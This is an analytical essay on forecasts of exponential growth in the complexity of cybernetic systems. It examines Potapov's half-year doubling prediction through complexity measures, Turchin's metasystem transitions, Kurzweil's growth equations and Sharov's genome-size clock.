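# Forecasts of Exponential Growth in the Complexity of Cybernetic Systems

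## Cybernetic systems, complexity and doubling time

In *Technological Singularity* (2018), the AI researcher Alexey Potapov predicted that a new kind of control system will emerge, that its complexity will double in less than half a year, and that it will surpass today's cybernetic systems in complexity within a few decades. He expects it to arrive through a metasystem transition, Turchin's term in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) for the appearance of a new level of control over systems that were previously the highest level.

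Biologists, historians, engineers and AI researchers have tried to measure how fast organisms, societies and machines grow, and they often express the result as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. A doubling time means little unless the reader knows which quantity is doubling. Potapov also gives a doubling time, for the complexity of cybernetic systems, but does not define complexity. He cites counts of neurons in nervous systems and transistors in computers as evidence.

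### Cybernetic systems

In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the name cybernetics for the science of control and communication in living organisms and machines. A cybernetic system regulates itself, or something else, by feedback, in which information about the result of an action changes the next action.

A living cell uses chemical feedback. Many bacteria make the amino acid tryptophan with their own enzymes. When tryptophan builds up, some of it attaches to a protein that then blocks the genes for those enzymes, and production falls. The brain uses nerve signals. For instance, when pressure sensors in the artery walls signal a rise in blood pressure, the brainstem slows the heart. In a computer-controlled chemical plant, a thermometer measures the temperature of a reactor, a program calculates the difference from the target, and a motor opens or closes the coolant valve. In a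 passage included in the American Society for Cybernetics' *Definitions of Cybernetics*, Ludwig von Bertalanffy, a founder of general systems theory, described the same feedback scheme in machines, organisms and social systems.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Cybernetics* gives a broader, formal definition. Each element of a cybernetic system has an input signal x(t), an output signal y(t), an internal state z(t), and two rules, f and g, which give the current state and output from the input and the earlier states. Joining the outputs of some elements to the inputs of others makes a system. Feedback control is the case with two parts, a controller and the thing it controls, which engineers call the "plant". One channel carries commands to the plant and another carries results back.

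This definition covers computers, nervous systems and whole organisms, as well as ecological, economic and social systems. The "existing cybernetic systems" in the prediction could therefore include the world economy. Elsewhere in the article, Potapov speaks of systems much more complex than a single human without tools, which is a far lower threshold. He does not say which of the two he means.

### Computing a doubling time

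Suppose a quantity measures N₁ at one date and N₂ at a date Δt later. If it grew by the same percentage every year in between, it went through ln(N₂/N₁) / ln 2 doublings. Dividing the elapsed time by that number gives the doubling time:

T = Δt · ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

The formula gives a doubling time for any two different measurements, even if the growth was not steady, and an error in either measurement affects the result. With more than two measurements, it is better to fit a line. Under steady percentage growth, the logarithm of the quantity rises by equal amounts in equal times, so the points fall on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are in base 2, the slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, and the doubling time T is one divided by the slope.

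If yearly counts of a hypothetical machine's parts are 100, 190, 420, 780 and 1,650, their base-2 logarithms are 6.64, 7.57, 8.71, 9.61 and 10.69. The least-squares line through these logarithms rises 1.01 per year, so the doubling time T is 0.99 years. The two-point formula gives nearly the same result for the first and last counts, 4 × 0.693 / ln 16.5 = 0.99 years. For neighbouring years, its results range from 10.5 months (190 to 420) to 13.4 months (420 to 780). A short doubling time calculated from two measurements close together in time is therefore somewhat suspect. Potapov's figure of less than half a year corresponds to a slope above 2.

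### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth with a constant doubling time:

N(t) = N₀ · 2^(t/T)

A quantity grows exponentially when its rate of growth is proportional to its size. Exponential growth can be slow. For example, savings that earn one percent interest a year take about seventy years to double. An exponential curve has a finite value at every date, so it never reaches infinity.

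Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity, at a definite date t*:

N(t) = C / (t* − t)

N doubles each time the time remaining until t* halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The standard example is world population before the 1970s, for which Korotayev (2022) gives the curve C / (2027 − t). *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* traces an equation of this kind to Heinz von Foerster's 1960 article in *Science*. On Korotayev's curve, a doubling that starts in 1827 takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, so infinitely many doublings fit in before 2027. The date at which such a curve becomes infinite is called its singularity, and the looser use of the word for a period of overwhelming technical change comes from this mathematical sense.

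Logistic growth starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling K, tracing an S-shaped curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k sets the speed and m is the date at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Far below the ceiling the doubling time is ln 2 / k, and it lengthens as the quantity grows. A quantity at 1 percent of its ceiling takes only 1.5 percent longer to double than it would under exponential growth. At 10 percent of the ceiling it takes 17 percent longer, at 25 percent it takes 58 percent longer, and past the halfway mark it never doubles again. Early measurements can therefore look the same under both curves. Potapov treats the S-shaped curve as the conservative extrapolation and expects growth to slow at some point, so his doubling time of under half a year applies only to the steep part.

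### Measures of complexity

The growth formulas work for any N, but for complexity, choosing N is the hard part. In *The Arc of Complexity*, an essay on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly says nobody knows whether a cucumber or a Boeing 747 is more complex. According to Kelly, the physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions of complexity, most of which apply only in narrow fields or cannot measure anything in practice. Even *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, an article that takes the trend towards a singularity seriously, says that complexity "is not well defined or measured".

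Five measures of complexity come up most often in this debate or are most relevant to it. To compare them, it helps to apply each to an adult human brain, a jet airliner, and a warehouse holding a million identical computer chips with ten billion transistors each.

**Component count** is the number of parts. The airliner has a few million, the brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the warehouse has 10¹⁶ transistors, more than a hundred thousand times the brain's count. But the warehouse's lead depends on what counts as a part. Counting the brain's synapses (the junctions between neurons, very roughly 10¹⁴ of them) instead of its neurons cuts the lead to about a hundredfold, and counting the molecules at each synapse would eliminate it.

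Counting components is also a problematic way to measure complexity within biology. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014), in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, points out that a lungfish has about 133 billion base pairs of DNA against a human's 3.2 billion, and an apple some 57,000 genes against about 22,300. Some estimates count only the functional part of a genome to avoid this problem. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts less weight on the number of elements than on what it calls qualitative complexity, which a system has if no simple description of it exists.

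**Description length** turns that idea into a number. It is the length of the shortest complete description of a system or, more exactly, of the shortest computer program that outputs that description. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity. Wikipedia's *Kolmogorov complexity* gives the example of a picture of the Mandelbrot set, a fractal, which takes 1.62 million bytes to store pixel by pixel but can be reproduced by a small program. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program for one computer will run on another once a fixed-length translator is added in front of it.

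By this measure the warehouse is barely more complex than a single chip. Its description is the description of one chip plus the instruction to repeat it a million times, and the number "one million" takes about 20 bits. The airliner's complexity also falls, since a few kinds of rivet account for a great many of its parts. The brain probably ranks first. Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a plain list of which neuron each synapse leads to would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is an upper limit, because regularities in the wiring would shorten the list, and nobody knows by how much. No general method exists for finding the shortest program for an arbitrary object, so compressing a description gives only an upper limit on the object's complexity.

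A worse problem is that description length is greatest for pure noise. The shortest program for a random string of digits is essentially one that prints it. For this reason, in *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett regards description length as a measure of randomness. He notes that even a genome's information content partly reflects "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could as well have gone another way.

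Bennett's alternative is **logical depth**, roughly the number of computing steps in an object's plausible history. Some random programs, run on a standard computer, would produce the object. If nearly all of these, weighted by their probability, need more than t steps, the object has a depth of at least t. Formally, let P(x) be the probability that a random program produces x, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if Pₜ(x)/P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ.

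A random string is shallow because the program that simply prints it is fast. A string of zeros is shallow too. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because they look random but a short, slow program produces them, though nobody had proved that they were deep when Bennett wrote. Age alone does not make something deep. An old rock, for example, has a long but uneventful history, which a computer could reproduce quickly.

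Depth is attractive because of what Bennett calls the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability, as the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains. On this view, the brain is very deep because billions of years of evolution and a lifetime of learning shaped it. The airliner is also deep because its designers and a long series of earlier aircraft shaped it. The warehouse of a million chips is hardly deeper than a single chip, because copying is quick.

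Gell-Mann and Lloyd deal with the problem of noise differently. They define **effective complexity** as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. *Measures of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives this as EC(x) = K(r), where r is the regularities in x and K is description length. Effective complexity is low for both crystals and noise, and highest for things in between.

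Effective complexity also fixes a flaw in the warehouse example. Chips of the same design differ at the level of atoms, so an atomic description would have to record a million different sets of accidental details. Effective complexity leaves out these details and includes only the design, just as it includes an airliner's design but not its scratches. Deciding what to leave out is harder for a brain, because the exact strength of a particular synapse might be a memory or an accident. Someone has to decide which details count before effective complexity can be measured, and two careful people could decide differently.

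In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (2015), Chaisson argues that information is too hard to define and measure across very different systems. He instead proposes a quantity that instruments can measure, **energy rate density**, which is the energy that flows through a system per unit of time and per unit of mass. It is about 2 ergs per second per gram (erg/s/g) for the Sun, 20,000 for a resting or lightly active human body, and 500,000 for modern society as a whole. Dividing by 10,000 converts these figures to watts per kilogram. Over the 14 billion years since the big bang, the highest values have risen as galaxies, stars, plants, animals and machines appeared in turn. This broad agreement with intuition is the main argument for the measure.

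For the three test objects the agreement is weaker. Chaisson puts jet aircraft at about 10^7.5 erg/s/g and the grey matter of a thinking brain at nearly a million, which places the airliner some thirty times above the brain. His own figure of 20 watts for the whole brain, spread over about 1.4 kilograms, gives only 140,000 erg/s/g and widens the gap to more than two hundredfold. The chips score zero while they are in their boxes. When running, a processor that weighs 30 grams and draws 300 watts would reach 10⁸ erg/s/g, more than the airliner. A million of them would score the same as one, because energy and mass rise together.

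Activity also changes the score. By Chaisson's figures, a person scores about 30,000 erg/s/g while fishing and about 200,000 while riding a bicycle. He accepts this because he holds that function adds to complexity along with structure. But the measure looks like a poor choice for a forecast about control systems. The formal definition of a cybernetic system deliberately leaves out mass and other physical properties and keeps only the information. By Chaisson's measure, an engineer who redesigned a chip to do the same work on half the power, at the same weight, would halve its complexity.

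### How the measure sets the doubling time

Suppose the number of components n in a system doubles every year. Other quantities calculated from n then grow at quite different rates.

| Quantity | What it might stand for | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| n | components | 12 months |
| n² | possible links between pairs of components | 6 months |
| n³ | possible groups of three | 4 months |
| 2ⁿ | possible states of n on-off switches | shrinks without limit |
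| log₂ n | bits needed to give one component an address | grows by 1 bit a year, so lengthens without limit |

The exact number of possible pairs is n(n − 1)/2, which for large n doubles as fast as n². More generally, raising a quantity to the power a divides its doubling time by a. The last row, log₂ n, grows linearly rather than exponentially. If it is 20 today, it takes twenty years to double, and the next doubling takes forty.

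Every row describes the same system, so a forecaster could reach Potapov's doubling time of half a year from quite slow growth. If the number of components doubles only every two years, its fourth power doubles every six months. Squaring the count is open to a fair objection, because n² counts possible links and real systems have far fewer. A neuron connects to thousands of others, not billions, and if the average number of links per component stays fixed, the number of actual links grows only as fast as n. But raising this objection requires knowledge of the system, since the growth curve alone cannot show which row to use.

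Component count and the length of the shortest description diverge most when a system grows by adding identical copies. A warehouse with a thousand identical chips has a thousand times as many components as one chip, which is about ten doublings, but its shortest description is only about ten bits longer, the space needed to write the number 1,000 in binary. If the warehouse took ten years to grow from one chip to a thousand, its component count doubled about once a year while its description gained about one bit a year. Bennett makes the same point with bacteria. One bacterium seems much more complex than none, but the bottleful of descendants it can quickly produce seems only slightly more complex than the first bacterium.

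Copies of a chip add more to a system's description length when they are not interchangeable. If a thousand chips are connected in an irregular network, the description must include the network, and if their memories hold different data, it must include the data. A growing computer system can therefore gain description length quickly, provided that the added material does not just repeat what is already there.

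Description length can double every few months only if information enters the system at a matching rate, either from outside or from a source of chance. The state of a program that runs without input or randomness, even one that rewrites itself, can be described after t steps by giving its starting state, the rules of the machine and the number t. The description can therefore grow by no more than about log₂ t bits, however elaborate the program's behaviour becomes. An intelligent machine that improved itself in isolation would not show exponential growth by this measure.

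If complexity is measured by logical depth, a long computation can add to it, but the doubling time still depends on which computer is taken as the standard. Bennett gives the example of a machine that needs t² + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t. A depth that doubles every year on the faster machine could double every six months on the slower one. Description length is less sensitive to this choice, since a change of computer adds at most a constant.

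Energy rate density gives the slowest growth of the five. In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson lists about 40,000 erg/s/g for hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago, 100,000 for farmers 10,000 years ago, 300,000 for industrial societies 200 years ago and 500,000 for the average person today. By the two-point formula, these figures give successive doubling times of about 220,000, 6,200 and 270 years. Growth has accelerated sharply, but the latest doubling time is still more than five hundred times too long for Potapov's prediction. It is also rough, since it falls to 73 years when calculated only for people in developed countries, for whom Chaisson gives about two million erg/s/g.

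Component count is the most natural reading of Potapov's prediction, since his examples are neurons and transistors, and the easiest to check. But the choice of measure affects the second half of the prediction, about exceeding existing systems, as much as the first. Someone who compares the number of transistors with the number of neurons can say that the warehouse overtook the brain long ago. By description length, it probably has not, and another million identical chips would add one bit to the warehouse's description.

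## The theoretical argument for ever faster growth

Potapov combines the idea of successive levels of control from Valentin Turchin's theory of metasystem transitions, which has no dates or growth rates, with dates from the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

### Turchin's chain of control

In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin starts from the newest and highest control device in an organism. Evolution makes copies of this device, and a new device arises that coordinates them. The copies and their coordinator form a metasystem. The new device regulates an activity that nothing regulated before. Turchin writes each such step as a short formula.

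The chain begins inside the cell, whose parts at first lie wherever chance puts them. Cilia and flagella then evolve and move these parts, so control of position is movement. This movement is unrelated to the surroundings until the cell can respond to a stimulus. Control of movement is therefore irritability, or the simple reflex. In a simple reflex, the stimulus triggers the response directly. A nerve net adds a control system between stimulus and response, and the response then depends on the animal's goal as well as on the stimulus. Turchin calls this control of irritability the complex reflex.

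An animal with only fixed reflexes cannot learn. Learning becomes possible with control of reflexes, which Turchin calls associating. If a whistle always accompanies a dog's food, the whistle alone will eventually make the dog salivate. But the dog can link only things it has experienced together. Turchin hypothesizes that human thinking is control of associating, the ability to link things that experience has never joined. His example is a person who has a nail but no hammer, notices a bronze bust of Napoleon and drives the nail with that. In Turchin and Joslyn's summary, the last step is control of thinking, which is culture. Potapov's list differs slightly because he calls the nerve-net stage "simple reflex", but his argument does not depend on the label.

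Turchin also explains why a transition should set off a burst of growth. Extra copies of a subsystem are of little use until something can coordinate them, so they multiply in large numbers only after a controller has begun to form. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, a web page by Turchin, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, gives the example of cells, which formed larger and larger bodies once they could cooperate. As subsystems multiply, a better controller becomes more worthwhile, which in turn makes further subsystems useful. This feedback speeds up the change until the system nears a new equilibrium, where growth slows. The law therefore predicts an S-shaped curve, but not its steepness or height.

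Turchin had a reason to expect one transition after another, at least in technology. People who can make a tool can also make a tool for making tools, and so on. Turchin's *From Step to Step* compares toolmaking to a child on a giant staircase, who cannot climb at all until they can manage the first step, and can then climb the rest.

The systems theorist Heylighen restated the theory more abstractly in *(Meta)systems as Constraints on Variation* (1995). Heylighen defines a system as a constraint on variety, so only some of the conceivable outcomes can occur. A fixed reflex, for instance, allows one response to a given stimulus. In a metasystem, the constraint can itself vary within limits, as when an animal's experience replaces one reflex with another. Heylighen treats transitions as phases of faster change within a continuous process, whereas Turchin describes discrete steps.

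Heylighen's list of the most important transitions has eleven entries, including the origin of life, multicellular differentiation and sexuality. Turchin and Joslyn's list has six and starts with movement. The choice of list affects a forecast because it determines the intervals between transitions. Heylighen and Joslyn wrote in their introduction to Principia Cybernetica's special issue *The Quantum of Evolution* that there was no consensus yet on many of the theory's topics.

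### Potapov's argument

The argument in Potapov's *Technological Singularity* (2018) can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Systems with a given level of control grow exponentially in capacity or complexity, at least until the next transition.
2. The time before the next transition shrinks geometrically, that is, by the same factor each time.
3. The growth rate rises geometrically from one transition to the next.
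4. Another transition will most likely happen within "a certain time range".

The conclusion is his prediction that the next system's complexity will double in less than half a year.

As evidence, Potapov cites Kurzweil's fifteen lists of key events and the counts of neurons and transistors, which he says have both grown exponentially, transistors much faster than neurons. He gives no dataset, fitted curve or error range for the half-year figure. To derive it from his premises, he would need today's doubling time and the factor by which a transition multiplies the growth rate, and he gives neither.

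The forecast depends heavily on the missing factor. Suppose, for illustration, that neuron counts doubled every 20 million years and transistor counts double every two years, so that the growth rate rose ten-million-fold. If one transition separates nervous systems from computers, the next system should double in about six seconds. If two transitions separate them, it should double in five and a half hours, and if three, in a little over three days. A doubling time of half a year would require about a dozen transitions, each speeding up growth only fourfold. The first three results are well below half a year, so Potapov's upper limit is conservative if his premises are true. But a forecaster can conclude very little from premises that are consistent with both six seconds and six months. Potapov's table of stages does not show how many transitions to count, because it ends with culture and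 has no entry for computers.

Potapov also says that the simplest extrapolation takes complexity to infinity in a finite time. This happens only if the growth rate rises fast enough as the intervals between transitions shrink. Suppose each interval is half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many transitions fit into twice the length of the first interval. If the growth rate doubles at each transition, every interval contains the same number of doublings and complexity becomes infinite. If the growth rate rises by only 50 percent each time, each interval contains three quarters as many doublings as the one before, and the total never exceeds four times the number in the first interval.

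It is also doubtful that the intervals shrink by a constant factor. Turchin dates composite tools, such as stone-tipped spears, to about 40,000 years ago, farming to about 7,000 years ago, iron smelting to 1300 BC, engines to the eighteenth century and computers to the twentieth. The gaps are roughly 33,000, 3,700, 3,000 and 200 years, so they shrink by factors of about 9, 1.2 and 15. Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, uses a coarser list, in which the transition to hunting took hundreds of thousands of years, the transition to agriculture took thousands, and the industrial transition has taken centuries so far. Three durations this rough would fit a geometric series, but they would also fit many other patterns.

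Other authors have extrapolated such series to a date. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* cites a formula by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, in which each interval between "mindsteps", or fundamental shifts in human thinking, is a quarter of the one before. The dates converge on 2053. Heylighen's Principia Cybernetica essay *The Socio-technological Singularity* describes a chart by Peter Peeters of the delay between a dozen discoveries and their practical use. The delays shrink along a line that reaches zero in 2000, which implies that discoveries would be applied instantly from then on. Sandberg warns that people have more data on recent events, find them more dramatic, and can easily pick events that suit their expectations.

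Potapov could have taken a definition of complexity from the literature he draws on. In *The Growth of Structural and Functional Complexity during Evolution*, Heylighen (1996) holds that complexity increases when a system's parts become more varied or more connected in at least one dimension, other things being equal. This definition can be used to show that complexity has risen, but not to calculate a doubling time. Heylighen also accepts that the result depends partly on which distinctions the observer makes. For example, a description of a building can stop at the bricks, but a useful model of a human body has to include molecules.

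Potapov also does not say which system will come next. His candidates include people linked into a "global brain", nanorobots in human brains, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He thinks the next system will most likely build on human culture, and he infers from the half-year doubling time that its hardware will not be purely biological. This reasoning is backwards, because the doubling time is itself unexplained and knowledge of the hardware could justify it.

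### Kurzweil's feedback equations

Turchin describes feedback in words, and Kurzweil writes equations for it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he uses V for the speed of computation per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

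V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which has the solution

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

This is plain exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / (c₁c₂). On these assumptions, computers that help people design better computers keep the doubling time constant but do not shorten it.

Kurzweil gets faster growth by adding the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assuming that these grow exponentially on their own:

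N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

In this last formula, W₀ is a constant and no longer the starting value. The growth is now double exponential, meaning the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Whenever resources double, the doubling time of knowledge halves, but it never reaches zero, so W stays finite at every date.

Kurzweil also fits a double exponential to twentieth-century computers. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his curve is

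log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

On this curve, the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and it does not fall to half a year until about 2072. Potapov takes his timeline from the same book, so he would need either a sudden jump in Kurzweil's curve at the next transition or a different quantity. Total computing power is one such quantity, since it grows faster than S when spending also rises.

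Sandberg objects to the way Kurzweil treats resources. If knowledge makes the economy richer, it should also increase N, and it is not clear why N should follow a fixed exponential instead. With N proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt ∝ W², and growth is hyperbolic. Sandberg discusses a general equation that covers this case and several others:

dW/dt = gW^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. The table compares four values of φ for a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 percent a year.

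| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | doubling time keeps lengthening |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | exponential |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | infinite after 10 years |

Diminishing returns correspond to φ below 1. Knowledge still helps to produce more knowledge, but less than proportionally, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. Adding diminishing returns to Kurzweil's version with growing resources makes dW/dt proportional to e^(c₄t)W^φ, and W then eventually grows as e^(c₄t/(1−φ)), an ordinary exponential. With φ at 0.5 and resources that double every five years, knowledge would settle into doubling every two and a half years. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore depends on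 φ being exactly 1, or on some other source of acceleration.

Kurzweil considers proportional returns conservative. In his view, independent innovations such as a better circuit type and a faster algorithm multiply each other's effects. But he also doubts that φ exceeds 1, since infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with apparently finite matter and energy. He suggests a small extra term instead, based on the value of networks:

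dW/dt = W + W ln W

This again gives a double exponential. Sandberg shows that the result is sensitive to the form of the equation, since W becomes infinite at a finite date if the logarithm is squared. Data from a limited period could hardly distinguish the two equations.

Some evidence points to diminishing returns. Under Rescher's law, which Sandberg cites, the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment. Exponentially growing investment would then produce first-rate findings at a constant rate. The law does not rule out exponential growth in technology, because second-rate findings may keep pace with investment and can still be useful, but it casts doubt on the assumption that returns are proportional to investment.

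### Where the two arguments fit

Sandberg distinguishes nine meanings of "technological singularity": accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflection point of a logistic curve, and infinite progress in a finite time. He places Kurzweil's law under accelerating change and self-improving technology, and Turchin's theory under a shift to a new form of organisation. Potapov's later argument draws on these three meanings and on the inflection point. He considers truly infinite progress physically impossible.

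Much of the weakness of Potapov's argument comes from combining Kurzweil's equations for growth rates with Turchin's theory of transitions, since neither covers both. Sandberg calls the metasystem model "largely qualitative rather than quantitative" and says that a transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. Potapov needs an equation to calculate how much a new level of control changes the growth rate.

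A model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which Sandberg also reviews, comes closer to such a link. In their data, wealth creation and innovation rise faster than population, as a power β greater than 1. Growth then accelerates toward a singularity, runs short of resources and collapses unless an innovation resets the limits. The time between the necessary innovations shrinks as 1/X^(β−1), where X is the city's size at the start of a cycle. With β at 1.2, the interval halves each time the city grows 32-fold. This would give Potapov's shrinking intervals, but only as a requirement for avoiding collapse. The model doesn't guarantee that the city will innovate fast enough.

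### Potapov's replies to objections

Potapov agrees that nothing grows exponentially forever, but argues that an S-shaped curve still leaves room for vast growth before it levels off. If the inflection point is a few decades away, he argues, the leading systems will by then be far more complex than today's. This is a good reply to critics who reject the forecast merely because infinite growth is impossible, but it assumes that the ceiling is far away, which is the point in dispute. Potapov says there are no signs of deceleration yet, though a ceiling is hard to spot early. Physics, at least, may already show signs of slowing, since David LePoire's logistic fit to its history, which Sandberg cites, has its midpoint in 1925. Potapov also expects growth to remain rapid after the inflection point, but a logistic curve has less than one doubling left by then.

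Potapov argues that his forecast does not depend on AGI, which some people doubt is possible. He says that genetic engineering could produce smarter people who improve genetic engineering, and that people already use computers to design better computers. These examples support the general claim that some further transition will happen, but not the half-year figure. According to Potapov, genetically modified people would take years to be born and educated, and AGI probably has the shortest doubling time of all the candidates. He gives no doubling time for any of them. The economist Robin Hanson's model is one of the few in Sandberg's survey with doubling times of months. In it, machines become able to replace human workers, and growth speeds up at least tenfold, partly because factories can build such machines on demand while people need years to grow up. Hanson's model could explain a figure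 like Potapov's, but it requires the kind of AI that Potapov wanted to leave out of the argument.

Potapov concedes in his last reply that nobody can say which transition will come next, but he holds that the forecast is still falsifiable because it specifies a time range, a doubling time and an outcome. A forecast of that form would be falsifiable, but he never states the time range, so if no transition has happened by 2050, he could say that it is still on its way. Without a complexity measure, the forecast is also too easy to confirm. Some count, such as the number of users of a new product, will nearly always be doubling in less than six months, because small numbers can double quickly. A testable version would have to specify the quantity, the systems to be overtaken and a date. One example is a forecast that by 2050 the number of processors in the largest jointly controlled computer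 network will have doubled at least twice a year for ten years.

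## Doubling times estimated from genomes, brains and written culture

Potapov's argument depends on a growth rate for each level of control, but he gives none. *Life Before Earth* (2013), by Alexei Sharov, a geneticist at the US National Institute on Aging, and Richard Gordon, a theoretical biologist, gives four doubling times, for genomes, brains, writing and modern civilization. Sharov and Gordon mainly wanted to know how old life is, but their doubling times, which fall from 376 million to about 20 years, allow a rough test of Potapov's premise that growth rates rise geometrically from one transition to the next.

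### Genome size as a clock

The genome estimate goes back to Sharov's *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006). Total DNA is a poor measure of complexity, as the lungfish example showed, because much of it can be extra copies of genes and of transposons, which are pieces of DNA that insert themselves throughout the genome. Sharov therefore uses a measure from the biologist Chris Adami and colleagues, the length of the DNA that is both functional and non-redundant. Like description length, this measure does not count repeats.

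An exact measurement would require knowing how much each base pair contributes to the organism's survival, so Sharov has to estimate. A mammal has about 3.2 billion base pairs, and mammal species share only 5 percent of them. The functional share must be higher, since some functional DNA is specific to one species. Transposons disrupt the functional regions they land in, and natural selection tends to remove these insertions. Long stretches without transposons are therefore probably functional. They make up 12 or 20 percent of the genome, depending on the minimum length counted, and Sharov settles on 15 percent.

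His other four points come from simpler estimates. Prokaryotes, such as bacteria, have cells without a nucleus, and eukaryotes have cells with one.

| Group | Genome used (million base pairs) | Functional share | Functional DNA (million base pairs) | First appearance (million years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prokaryotes | 0.5, the smallest known | all | 0.5 | 3,500 |
| Eukaryotes | 2.9, the smallest known | all | 2.9 | 2,000 |
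| Worms | 97 | 75% | 73 | 1,000 |
| Fish | 400 | one third | 133 | 500 |
| Mammals | 3,200 | 15% | 480 | 125 |

On a logarithmic scale the five points lie close to a straight line:

log₁₀ y = 8.64 + 0.89x

Here y is functional DNA in base pairs and x is time in billions of years, with negative values for the past. A slope of 0.89 means functional DNA grew 7.8-fold every billion years. The doubling time is log₁₀ 2 / 0.89, or about 338 million years. Sharov and Gordon give 376 million years for what appears to be the same line and do not explain the difference.

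The line reaches a single base pair, where the logarithm is zero, 8.64 / 0.89 = 9.7 billion years ago. Because the Earth is only about 4.5 billion years old, Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and arrived as bacterial spores, an idea known as panspermia. The 9.7-billion-year figure does not quite agree with their doubling time of 376 million years. Growing from one base pair to today's value on the line requires 28.7 doublings, which would take 10.8 billion years at that rate.

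Their error range of ±2.5 billion years comes from a sensitivity test. Sharov changed the dates of the two oldest points by up to 300 million years and their sizes by up to a factor of two. The resulting growth rates ranged from 4.6-fold to 15.3-fold per billion years, equivalent to doubling times of about 450 and 250 million years.

Sharov also explains why genome growth should be exponential. A gene that improves DNA copying protects every other gene, including those that evolve later. New genes usually arise from copies of old ones, so a larger genome offers more raw material. A larger genome also supports more kinds of cells and chemical reactions in which a new gene can be useful. These three effects make a genome's growth rate roughly proportional to its size.

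### How far the genome data can be trusted

Ordinary regression treats the dates as exact. Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, point out that errors in the dates spread the points sideways and so make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line takes longer to come down to one base pair, which makes life look older than it is. The true slope is larger than the fitted one by the factor

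λ = 1 + σ_w² / σ_b²

where σ_w is the typical dating error and σ_b is the spread of the true dates. Marzban and colleagues put the error at roughly 500 million years and the spread at 1.36 billion, so λ is about 1.14. The correction moves the best estimate of the origin from about 9.5 to 8.5 billion years ago, which is still long before the Earth formed.

Correcting for dating errors has a much larger effect on the error range. Marzban and colleagues calculate a 95 percent prediction interval, the range that should contain a single new observation 95 percent of the time. Without the correction, the most recent origin within the interval is 7 billion years ago. With it, the interval just includes 4.5 billion years ago, so the data are consistent with life having begun on Earth.

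The result is also fairly weak in the other direction, because the same interval would allow today's leading genome to have only 100,000 functional base pairs, while Sharov's figure for mammals is 480 million. Marzban and colleagues reply that a prediction interval does not show which of the values inside it are more likely. One of their reviewers, Yuri Wolf, wanted a proper comparison of 4.5 and 8.5 billion years, which they did not add. Moving the best estimate to 4.5 billion years would require a λ of about 2.7. By their formula, that means typical dating errors of 1.8 billion years, but the largest error they consider plausible is about one billion years.

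For a forecast of growth, the slope matters more than when life began. The correction changes the slope only modestly, shortening the doubling time from 338 to about 300 million years.

The assumption that growth was steady is a more serious problem. Eugene Koonin, who reviewed the 2006 article, objected that it represents prokaryotes with a single point, although they were the only life on Earth for the first 1.5 to 2 billion years. He knew of no evidence that their largest genomes grew during that time. Muro, Ballesteros and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition*, likewise hold that all organisms stayed at the level of simple prokaryotes for almost half the history of life.

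Newer estimates of early genomes make steady growth even harder to believe. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates the most recent common ancestor of all living things to about 4.2 billion years ago and estimates that its genome had at least 2.5 million base pairs. That genome is five times the size Sharov used for prokaryotes and 700 million years older. If this ancestor replaces his prokaryote point, the doubling time rises to about 540 million years and the line reaches one base pair 15 billion years ago, before the big bang. Growth was presumably fast at first and then stalled, in which case no straight line through the later points can date the origin.

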